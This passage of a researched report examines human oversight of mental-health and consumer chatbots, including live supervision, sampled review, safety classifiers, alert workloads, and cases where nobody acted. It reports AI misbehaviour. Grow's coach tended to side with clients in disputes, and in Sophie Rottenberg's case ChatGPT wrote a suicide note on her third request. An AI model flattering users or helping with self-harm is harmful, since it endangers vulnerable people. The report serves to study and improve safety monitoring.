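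This arrangement resembles the between-session coaching tool described earlier, with the advantage that the chatbot supports the same course of treatment the patient and therapist are working on. If Joan had been in such a group, somebody would have expected her at the next session and could have asked about her sleep. As with Therabot, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the supervision, because patients who do well in this arrangement have had a therapist, a group and a chatbot.

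### Live supervision of Google's AMIE

The best detailed study of live monitoring comes from general medicine. AMIE is a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston talked to it in the days before an urgent care appointment. Google's parent company paid for the study.

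One of seven doctors watched all of each conversation over a video call, with the patient's screen shared and the doctor's camera and microphone off. The researchers trained the doctors to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, or a potential for clinical harm. Afterwards the doctor spoke to the patient on the same call and corrected any errors. This arrangement meets all four conditions for meaningful oversight about as fully as any could.

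The doctors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they spoke up about three. One doctor asked more questions to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE, which had treated a past operation as still to come. The headline figure of zero counts only stops, so it excludes these three. Zero stops in 100 conversations is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

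Brodeur and colleagues point out that patients knew a doctor was watching and may have behaved differently because of it. This could be a much bigger problem in emotional support, where users value their privacy highly and might not send some messages if a doctor were watching.

The researchers also excluded patients whose complaint was about mental health, because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. One such patient still entered the study because they had booked the appointment for something else, and had to leave when the real concern came out during the chat. A service that tries to screen out vulnerable people by asking why they have come will miss some of them for the same reason.

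Supervision took a lot of effort, with one doctor watching each conversation. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer. The five supervisors interviewed, out of seven, said they helped patients with logins, microphones and screen sharing before the chat could start, then mostly observed. They thought AMIE was thorough, but worried that it might reinforce patients' health anxiety and that patients or clinicians might rely on it too much.

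The study also used a second, looser form of oversight, which worked less well. The researchers sent each transcript to the clinician who would see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported that they had no chance to read the transcript or its summary before the appointment. Slow file transfer was part of the reason. A clinic that counted every transcript it sent as reviewed would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

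An earlier version of AMIE, tested with simulated patients, needed less supervision. It took the patient's history but gave no advice, and sent its proposed diagnoses and treatment plan to a doctor, who decided what to tell the patient. This works in medicine because asking questions can be separated from giving advice. In emotional support, the conversation itself is the help, so there is no single document at the end for a clinician to approve.

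### How rare close oversight is in research

The close oversight in the Therabot and AMIE trials is unusual. Olisaeloka and colleagues searched for studies of generative AI chatbots built for mental health and found 21, from 11 countries, published between 2023 and 2025. They name only seven in which people monitored the chatbot or kept in contact with participants while it was in use. In one of these, the research team only stayed in touch with participants. In another, counsellors supervised replies in real time, and in a third, therapists controlled an augmented-reality exposure exercise and could end it at any point. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

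Reviewers can get a higher figure by defining oversight more broadly. In *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found human or expert oversight in 15 of 24 reports on chatbots that support people with cancer. Their definition includes experts who helped to write or check the content before any patient saw it. Only four of the 24 reports assessed safety or adverse events, or planned to.

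Drug trials have to record adverse events, meaning anything harmful that happens to a participant during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that two of the 21 mental health studies formally monitored adverse events, the Therabot trial and a trial of a generative version of the chatbot Woebot. The Woebot researchers recorded no serious harm and four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking.

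None of the 21 studies defined what an adverse event would be for a chatbot. The Therabot trial had up to 13 if the term means a harmful reply, and up to 15 if it means a participant in danger, though some of those participants may have been in danger for reasons unrelated to Therabot. A study in which nobody read the conversations could report no adverse events under either definition and look safer than the Therabot trial, even if its users had been in more danger.

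## Clinical services that review conversations at scale

The Therabot team could read every message because only about a hundred people were using the chatbot. Grow Therapy, a US company with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians in its network, runs a much larger service. Its chatbot, called coach, talks to clients between therapy sessions and held 352,649 conversations in ten months.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversees those conversations. Software checks all of them, and clinicians read the ones it selects plus a random sample. The paper calls this "human on the loop" and argues that it is safer than having clinicians read everything. Three of the five authors are employees of the company, one advises it and one works with it on research.

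### How Grow oversees coach

Oversight starts before any client sees the product. Licensed psychologists wrote the instructions for coach's language model, which limit it to helping clients reflect and practise skills from therapy. The model is not supposed to diagnose, change a treatment plan, guide anyone through trauma or handle a crisis.

The team tests each new version of the chatbot on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they have been taking higher doses of a prescribed medicine. A separate language model scores the conversations using a rubric that clinicians wrote, and the team checks a sample of its scores against human ratings. Testers, including an outside security firm, also try to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. If a version passes, the team releases it to some real clients first and compares it with the current version.

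When a client sends coach a message, two models process it at the same time. One writes the reply. The other looks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, a violent partner or a medical emergency. If it finds none, the client gets the reply. If the concern is moderate, coach asks about the client's safety and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays the 988 crisis line number and sends an alert to the therapist's online portal. The therapist then decides whether to turn coach back on. Smalley writes in *Building coach*, a post on Grow's engineering blog, that the company's clinical team can also restore access after a false alarm.

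No human is involved until someone opens the alert. Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, confirms that nobody reads the conversations live. Therapists can read their clients' conversations afterwards and switch coach off for any client. Grow does not offer coach to minors or to clients in Illinois, Maine or Nevada, three of the states that ban AI therapy chatbots.

Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then use these scores to help review some of the conversations. They prioritize safety alerts, read low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often than others, and add a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison. A serious alert can therefore reach both the client's therapist and a reviewer who checks whether the system worked.

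### What the reviewers found

Scult and colleagues report that clinicians reviewing conversations found Coach was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need, which interrupted the conversation. The team adjusted the thresholds and reports that this reduced false alarms without making the system worse at detecting real danger.

Coach was also too quick to take the client's side in disputes with other people. It repeated the client's view of the other person and didn't help the client think about their own part in the conflict. The team traced this partly to coach's memory, because the more of the client's account the model was given, the more it adopted the client's point of view. Engineers reduced how much past conversation it could use, and its scores for avoiding excessive agreement improved. The paper gives no figures for either fix.

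These examples show that sampled review can reveal excessive agreement, which someone approving replies one at a time might never notice because each sympathetic reply can look fine by itself. The repair may have had a drawback, though, since a coach that retains less of what a client has said may be less likely to connect three weeks of bad sleep with a bleak remark tonight.

Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged for it as in unflagged ones, so using the flags is much better than picking conversations at random. Scult and colleagues say the flags captured "a substantial proportion" of the quality problems, but that proportion depends on how many conversations the software flagged, which they don't report. The table shows how the proportion changes with the number flagged. The results are the same whether poor conversations are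 common or rare.

| Share of all conversations flagged | Share of all poor conversations that the flags catch |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% |

If the software flags one conversation in ten, it misses more than two-thirds of the poor ones, and reviewers would find those mainly through the random sample. The fourfold figure may also be too high. The paper doesn't say whether reviewers knew which conversations the software had flagged, and a reviewer who knows a conversation got a low score may be more inclined to find fault with it.

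### How many crises the software misses

Scult and colleagues don't report how many conversations clinicians read or how many crises the software missed. *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026), a company white paper, says only that clinicians review "a portion" of all interactions. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* tells therapists that clinicians carry out "routine reviews", while the help page says staff may read messages "on rare occasions". Both could be true if the team regularly reviews a small sample, because it would then rarely read any one client's messages.

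When Grow Therapy launched coach in April 2026, it announced that its safety system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns in the relevant conversations its staff had checked (Grow Therapy, 2026). The company did not say how many concerns there were or how reviewers found them. If reviewers mostly read conversations the system had already flagged, they had little chance of finding concerns it had missed.

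To be 95% confident that the system catches more than 99% of genuine cases, reviewers need to check about 300 such cases and find that it missed none. If one conversation in a hundred contains a genuine case, they would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations.

In June 2026, Grow Therapy (2026) announced that a Stanford team would test leading AI models on real cases from coach, with psychiatrists judging the responses. But the cases come from conversations that Grow's software flagged for human review, so the study can't show what the software missed.

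*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on misses. It audited 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from another company, Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Ash has two safeguards, the model that talks to the user and a separate classifier that screens for suicide and self-harm risk.

The researchers had a language model check each conversation four times for the same risks. Clinicians read the conversations where it found a possible risk that Ash's classifier had not, and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The classifier and the language model had both flagged another 456 conversations. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier missed about 15% of the genuine cases that the language model found. The model talking to the user still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed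 cases, but not in the other three, which were all about self-harm.

One user invented a code of shapes and colours, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm or suicide and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages.

The audit also shows how reviewers' workload depends on the threshold. In the first 10,000 conversations, clinicians read any that the classifier had missed but at least one of the four readings had flagged, a total of 276. For the second 10,000, the researchers required three positive readings, and clinicians had 68 to read. The stricter rule seems to have had little downside, since all three self-harm conversations without crisis resources had been flagged at least three times.

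The language model could have missed cases too, so clinicians also read 600 of the conversations, chosen at random, without knowing how the software had rated them. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash fails to do so in at most 0.5% of all conversations. However, only 1% of the conversations involved such a risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean that Ash failed in half of the conversations that did. The true rate is probably much lower, but six cases are too few to show it. Offering crisis resources also counted as a success whether or not any person learned of the danger.

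*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, a monitor that is not tied to any one chatbot. ASTRA uses the language model GPT-5 to read a whole conversation and check for eight kinds of problem. To test it, clinicians wrote 100 conversations and were told to make half of the problems subtle, such as a user calling life "pointless". ASTRA caught every conversation in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm (95% confidence interval 84% to 100%), but only 74% of those in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts and 68% of those in which the chatbot was rude or otherwise inappropriate.

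ASTRA was therefore better at detecting people in danger than at detecting bad replies to them. In Joan's conversation, it might well have flagged her 11.20 message but accepted the warm reply, which contained no question about suicide. Invented conversations are also an easier test than real ones if clinicians write subtle hints in ways that other clinicians and language models easily recognise.

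A monitor can also flag too much. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* (Yang and Ha, 2026) applied simple rules to 139 AI-written summaries of Korean counselling sessions to find problems such as unsupported claims. The rules flagged 127 of the summaries, which would leave a reviewer with almost as much to read as before.

### What happens after an alert

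If Joan had been a Grow client, her 11.45 p.m. message would probably have triggered the highest level of concern. Coach would have paused and shown her the 988 number. An alert would also have appeared in her therapist's dashboard, but the therapist may well have been asleep.

Scult and colleagues don't report how quickly therapists respond to alerts or how often they contact the client. Grow Therapy's *Clinical Risk Consultation Request*, a page for therapists, describes an alert as "an opportunity to follow up with your client directly" and suggests a suicide risk assessment or a safety plan, but sets no deadline. Grow's therapists are independent contractors and, according to the page, keep full responsibility for safety decisions. They can ask the company's clinical team for advice, but the team usually takes one or two business days to answer and doesn't handle emergencies.

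This is still far more than Joan would get from most consumer apps. The person who receives the alert knows her, has the training to judge what she meant, and can phone her in the morning. But coach stops talking to her at the worst moment of her night, and if she doesn't call 988, she may be alone until morning. Grow Therapy's *Use coach in the iOS mobile app* warns clients that coach is not a crisis tool. Grow also advises therapists not to use it with clients who have active psychosis or are in a severe crisis, but Joan was neither psychotic nor in crisis when she started typing.

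Joan's therapist might also lack the context, because clients can switch to a private mode in which the therapist sees only the messages that the software flags as a possible safety concern. If Joan had used it, her therapist would have received the 11.45 message, and perhaps the one from 11.20, but would not have known about the sleep or the sister.

A company can reduce the delay by having its own staff on duty. Lyra Health says in *What AI With "Human-in-the-Loop" Means at Lyra* (2026) that its software immediately sends conversations with signs of risk to a 24-hour care team that can step in. If the system works as described, it would have put a trained person in touch with Joan the same night. Lyra publishes no figures on how often or how quickly the team steps in, so it is hard to say whether its clients are safer than Grow's.

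### Could clinicians read every conversation?

Scult and colleagues conclude that experts cannot feasibly review every output at the scale that mental health care needs. By their figures, Coach averaged about 1,160 conversations a day. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 193 hours a day, or 32 reviewers working six hours each. Grow would have to employ about 45 reviewers to cover days off.

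A company with 25,000 clinicians in its network could find 45 reviewers, but it might not be willing to pay for them. At an assumed $50 an hour, they would cost about $3.5 million a year, or a little over $8 per conversation, and clients pay nothing extra to use coach.

Ten minutes per conversation may also be too high an estimate. Smalley reports about 600,000 messages in 100,000 conversations, or six per conversation, and coach presumably wrote about half of them. If a clinician can read and judge six messages in two minutes, the daily work falls to 39 hours, which six or seven reviewers could do. But Grow introduced coach gradually, so recent days were probably busier than the average.

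Scult and colleagues also object that reviewers lose concentration when they watch for rare errors, and the vigilance experiments support this. But the objection applies mainly to giving a few people hundreds of conversations each. Over half of the therapists in Grow's network, or more than 12,500, have at least one client who uses coach. If the conversations were spread evenly among them, each therapist would read one about every eleven days. Reading a short conversation with a client they know is a very different task from the one Mackworth's observers had.

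Some therapists would have many more conversations than others, and Grow would have to decide whether to pay them for the time and how to handle private mode. Still, therapists can already open most of these conversations, and the paper would have been more convincing if it had reported how often they do.

Reading every conversation afterwards would be too slow to replace the safety model, but it would let Grow find crises that the software missed.

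Approving each reply before it is sent would be harder, mainly because it would require night shifts and delay every reply. The amount of reading is a smaller problem. If the coach sends three replies per conversation, or about 3,500 a day, approving them at 30 seconds each would take 29 hours of work per day.

### Alan's Mo

Alan, a French health insurer that also runs a medical chat service, started by having doctors check every message from its chatbot, Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports on three weeks of this arrangement in autumn 2024. Alan funded the study and employs five of its six authors.

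Mo answered patients' medical questions immediately, and a doctor monitoring the chat live had to rate each reply within 15 minutes. Patients could therefore read a reply before the doctor did. The doctor could stop Mo at any time, or hide a bad reply and take over the conversation. At the end, the doctor had to speak to the patient in the chat, confirm or correct Mo's advice and answer any remaining questions.

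Doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 replies as poor and hid three more. They judged 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent, and found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. Patients typically answered Mo in about a minute, and Mo sent only about four messages per conversation, so some conversations could have ended before the fifteen-minute deadline for a doctor to look at them.

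The review workload was manageable. Mo sent about 60 replies a day, and *Is AI ready for patients?* reports that Alan's medical chat had 18 doctors, who also answered other patients. The study provides little evidence about emotional support because Mo passed conversations with signs of mental distress to humans.

Alan's *Mo Beta Program Terms & Conditions* (March 2026) say that Mo now gives guidance on mental as well as physical health. Doctors no longer check every reply. Software assesses each reply after Mo sends it, and a health professional reviews the replies it flags and a random sample of about 0.5%. The professional can have Mo send a correction or can phone the member. Alan aims to complete these reviews within 15 minutes between 7 a.m. and midnight, and within three hours overnight.

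In the 2024 study, doctors objected to 48 of 1,265 replies. A random 0.5% sample would have included about six replies, and quite possibly none of the 48. Finding bad replies now depends almost entirely on the software's flags, and Alan doesn't state in its terms how many the software misses.

If Joan had written to Mo at 11.45 pm and the software had flagged the exchange, a health professional should have seen it by midnight. She would have closed the app by then, but Alan has its members' phone numbers, so the professional could have called her. If she had written half an hour later, the target would have been 3.15 am. According to the terms, the software assesses Mo's reply, not the member's state of mind. If Mo had answered her kindly and given her a helpline number, the software might not have flagged the exchange, and no professional would have called her.

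## Human review of flagged conversations in consumer chatbots

A company that runs a general-purpose assistant, unlike Alan, may not have its users' phone numbers, so if it wants someone to check on a user in danger, it has to find out beforehand whom to contact. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT. When software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer looks at it, and a parent or friend may then get a short message.

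### How OpenAI's alerts work

OpenAI started with teenagers, announcing in *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025) that parents could link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts. If the software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, "a small team of specially trained people" reviews the situation, and OpenAI contacts the parent if the team sees signs of acute distress. The company wrote that it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent.

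According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. Parents can't read the conversations.

OpenAI extended the idea to adults on 7 May 2026 with a feature called Trusted Contact. A user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice by email, by text message or in the app.

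The notice includes the general reason it was sent and a request that the contact check in, but no details of the chat. The sample notice in OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the software may have misread the conversation and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the person safe.

| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Teenagers whose account is linked to a parent's | Adults whose chosen contact has accepted |
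| What can lead to an alert | Signs of serious self-harm; a ban for conversations about violence | Talk of suicide that suggests serious danger |
| Warning to the user before review | OpenAI describes none | Yes |
| Who gets the notice | One parent or guardian | One adult of the user's choice |
| How the user can leave | Unlink the accounts, which notifies the parent | Remove the contact in settings |

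The launch announcement for Trusted Contact referred to self-harm in general, but the help page refers only to suicide. Someone who cuts themselves without wanting to die might therefore be covered by the announcement but not by the help page.

Warning users first lets them reach out to their contact themselves, which may be better than having a company do it. It also lets those who want nobody to know remove the contact. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing the contact stops a notice already under review.

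OpenAI uses more human review than the law generally requires. Under China's final Measures, software alone could alert a relative, while OpenAI has a person check every notice before it goes out. American laws on companion chatbots require only a referral, and some companies have relied on referrals. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that the Claude app would show a banner with crisis resources when software detected a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. Such a banner alerts only the user. Google has told users of its Gemini assistant that human reviewers read some chats to help improve its products, but this review is sampled and isn't meant to find people in danger.

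### What would have happened to Joan

If Joan had signed up for Trusted Contact in the spring and the software had flagged her 11.45 message, she would probably have seen the warning before she closed the app at 11.52. If the reviewers had met their target, her contact would have received a text by about 12.45 a.m., but may well have been asleep.

The contact would have learned from the text that Joan had discussed suicide, but not about the three weeks of bad sleep or the trouble at work. A friend, though, might already know about both and could knock on her door.

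The software would also have had to flag the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation, as Joan's did. ChatGPT can also draw on "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

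In OpenAI's tests, these changes improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. The company doesn't give the starting rate. If the improvement is relative, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe. The tests measured only ChatGPT's replies. The changes might have led ChatGPT to ask Joan about suicide at 11.20, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the software that alerts reviewers uses the same context.

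If Joan had not signed up, apparently no reviewer would have seen her conversation through this process. According to the help page, a conversation goes to human review only if ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify their contact. An adult without a contact can't get that warning. OpenAI may still read such a conversation for other reasons, such as enforcing its rules on violence, but not to get help to someone like Joan.

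### How easily users can find the feature

Trusted Contact therefore depends on people signing up before they need it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) tested how easily they could. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users. When a colleague who had never used ChatGPT opened an account, set-up included a prompt to choose a voice but no mention of Trusted Contact.

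The colleague then asked about Trusted Contact directly. ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone types about suicidal thoughts. By then the user is already in distress, and the contact might take up to a week to accept. OpenAI also reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

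Specialists whom NPR interviewed saw some value in the feature. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought it should ideally be offered to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried it and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Her organisation runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, and people in its focus groups had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly.

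Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was more doubtful that the feature would help people who have never told anyone how they feel. Lockman said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and that a chatbot's suggestion may not be enough to overcome that belief. A trained clinician would help the patient work out whom to choose. Even so, Lockman considered the feature another chance to connect someone with human support.

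Lockman's objection applies to Joan, who wrote that everybody would manage without her. She might have named a friend in the spring, when she was well, but she would have had little reason to look for the setting then. At 11.45 that night she had every reason to use it, but she may not have wanted to trouble anyone. Asking all users to name someone when they open an account would reach those with little reason to look for the setting, though it would add one more screen to click through.

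### What OpenAI does not disclose about its reviewers

OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team of specially trained people. Its pages on parental alerts and Trusted Contact don't give the team's size, the reviewers' qualifications, how often they make mistakes or how long reviews take. The team aims to finish reviews within one hour, but no published result shows how often it does.

A network of more than 260 doctors advised OpenAI on its Trusted Contact feature, but the company doesn't say that any of them review conversations. It also doesn't say how much of a conversation a reviewer sees.

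The reviewers' power also seems narrow. As OpenAI describes Trusted Contact, they decide whether to send the notice but don't join the conversation or phone the user. When the parental alerts launched, OpenAI was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and no parent could be reached. The later help page on parental controls doesn't describe a procedure for contacting them.

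The reviewers may not have enough time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. This may not be the team that handles alerts, but if it is, or if the alert team is similarly staffed, the one-hour target is optimistic.

Error rates matter because even experts disagree about such conversations. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations, they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, a rate similar to that among Bentley's clinicians. There is no obvious reason to expect much more agreement on whether a user is in danger, though that is a different question.

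### An outside test of the parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's parental alerts by posing as teenagers. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without any alert reaching the parent accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

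Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The totals in the headline don't show how many emergencies OpenAI missed, because many prompts came from the same accounts and some may not have called for an alert. The lack of alerts for the new accounts is harder to excuse, because the testers had discussed suicide openly.

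The Youth AI Safety Institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. One possible reason is that a long history makes a false alarm less likely. But this approach would fail a teenager who opens an account during a crisis, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's stated preference for too many alerts over too few.

The test can't show which part of the process failed. The software may never have flagged the conversations, or reviewers may have read them and decided that nobody was in danger, perhaps because the conversations looked like tests. The first problem would call for a more sensitive detector, and the second for better reviewer training or clearer rules. OpenAI could find out which happened by checking its own records.

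The institute also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during many days of testing, even when the testers told ChatGPT they were 13. A teenager who lies about their age when signing up may therefore have no parental alerts. The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it tests, but says it has complete editorial independence. Common Sense Media had earlier advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and one of its directors called them "a good starting point", which suggests it was not hostile from the beginning. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered the test alongside OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT.

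### How much there would be to read

One response to these gaps would be to ask OpenAI to review every conversation that suggests a risk of suicide, whether or not the user has signed up for anything. The company's figures allow a rough estimate of how much work this would take.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Joan's messages might count towards the second figure but not the first, because she never mentioned a plan. The 0.15% figure therefore probably undercounts the users a reviewer would want to know about. OpenAI warns that both estimates could change substantially as its methods improve.

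ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the software caught 90% of those people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1.08 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly. Only 12% of the flags would be correct. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged person, the reviews would take about 1.5 million hours a week. OpenAI would need about 50,000 reviewers, each reading for 30 hours a week.

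Software can be accurate even when few of the cases it flags are real. Keeping wrongful flags to 1% of users a week is already demanding, because each message is another chance for a mistake. To meet that limit when a typical user sends 50 messages a week and errors are independent, the software can wrongly flag only one in 5,000 harmless messages. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

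OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion. If the share at risk hasn't changed, 1.8 million people are at risk each week, and the same software would create 2.3 million hours of reading. OpenAI could reduce the work by raising the threshold for a flag. The table shows four possible settings for 1.2 billion users, still at ten minutes per flagged conversation. The first two columns are assumptions chosen to show the trade-off and do not describe OpenAI's software.

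| People at risk whom the software catches | Other users it wrongly flags | People to review each week | Share of flags that are real | People at risk missed | Hours of review each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 13.6 million | 12% | 180,000 | 2.3 million |
| 80% | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 55% | 360,000 | 440,000 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 1.2 million | 90% | 720,000 | 200,000 |
| 30% | 0.001% | 550,000 | 98% | 1.26 million | 92,000 |

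Moving from the first setting to the second seems worthwhile. It misses another 180,000 people, which is a lot, but it removes four-fifths of the work, and the remaining reviewers would spend more than half their time on people in real danger. Later increases are harder to justify. Between the third setting and the fourth, the number of people to review falls by about 650,000, but five in six of those were at risk. Once most flags are real, a company can save reviewers' time only by ignoring people who need help. Even the strictest setting would need about 3,000 reviewers.

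If reviewers spent two minutes on each conversation, their work would fall by four-fifths at every setting. But Joan's conversation lasted more than an hour, and a reviewer with two minutes might read little beyond the flagged message.

The share of users at risk has little effect on review hours at the lowest threshold, because nearly all the work there comes from false alarms. If the true share were 0.3%, double OpenAI's estimate, reviewers would need only about 12% more hours at this first setting, but nearly twice as many at the third.

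A second program could read each flagged conversation in full before any person does. If it kept 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, the first setting would leave about 2 million people to review, fewer than the second setting does. Together, the two programs would catch 81% of the people at risk if their mistakes were independent. If both programs overlook people who hint, as Joan did at 11.20, the second program would not help them.

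Some of the "false" alarms would also be worth reading, because the calculation counts anyone without explicit signs of planning or intent as wrongly flagged. That could include people who are having suicidal thoughts but haven't made a plan.

### What the reviewers add, and how sign-ups limit the work

OpenAI avoids most of this work by reviewing adults' conversations for Trusted Contact only if they have signed up for it. If 1% of users, or 12 million people, had signed up and were at the same risk as everyone else, every number of people and hours in the table would fall to a hundredth of its value. The second setting would then leave about 26,000 people to review a week, which would take roughly 150 reviewers, and the third would need fewer than 70. Users who sign up may well be at higher risk, though, since people who have been suicidal before have more reason to want the feature.

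Under the first setting, the software would wrongly flag about 120,000 of these users a week. Without human review, a friend or relative of each user would receive a needless, alarming message. Reviewers who let through one false alarm in twenty would cut that number to about 6,000.

Reviewers can also dismiss flags that were correct. The software would correctly flag about 16,000 people, and if reviewers dismissed a tenth of them, about 1,600 notices that should have gone out would not. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations also can't find the people the software misses. To find them, OpenAI would need someone to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, as Grow and Slingshot have done.

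OpenAI also has a financial incentive to keep sign-ups low, because a feature that few people can find is much cheaper to staff. If the company followed Wilcox's advice and offered Trusted Contact to everyone, and 30% of users accepted, the second setting would need about 4,400 reviewers instead of 150. OpenAI would have to hire them, let reviews run past the one-hour target, or raise the threshold and miss more of the people who had signed up. There is no evidence that OpenAI keeps the feature obscure for this reason, but if it published enrollment, the number of reviewers and actual review times, outsiders could tell whether the team could handle more users.

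## Cases in which no human learned of the danger or none acted

Oversight can fail because software doesn't recognise that a user is in danger, because it recognises the danger but alerts nobody, or because a person reads the conversation and decides not to tell anyone who could help. Three well-documented cases, all involving ChatGPT, together show all three failures. Two ended in the user's suicide and the third in an attack on other people. The key conversations in all three took place before September 2025, when OpenAI introduced its first alerts to parents.

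### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had been seeing a therapist and living with her parents, one of whom is a psychologist who studies depression. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her therapist did not know she was suicidal, and she had not told her parents or her best friend how bad things were.

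Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, did not learn about the chatbot until months later, when the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Reiley gave the log to NPR. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and listed steps including seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling the 988 crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note for her, but wrote one the third time she asked.

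Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a failure to detect the danger, since no person is known to have seen her messages while she was alive. But ChatGPT's replies show that the software could recognise what she was telling it. NPR doesn't report whether a separate system flagged her messages.

ChatGPT suggested 988, which most American laws on companion chatbots now require when a user mentions suicide. Nobody knows whether Rottenberg called. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore, partly because so much of it was in bullet points. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her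 therapist.

Sampled review would probably have missed her because she mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes, job applications and names for a puppy. Reading the whole log at two minutes a page would take 60 hours. Review of flagged conversations would have had a much better chance of catching the danger, because asking for a suicide note is such an explicit warning sign that even software that scores messages one at a time should flag it.

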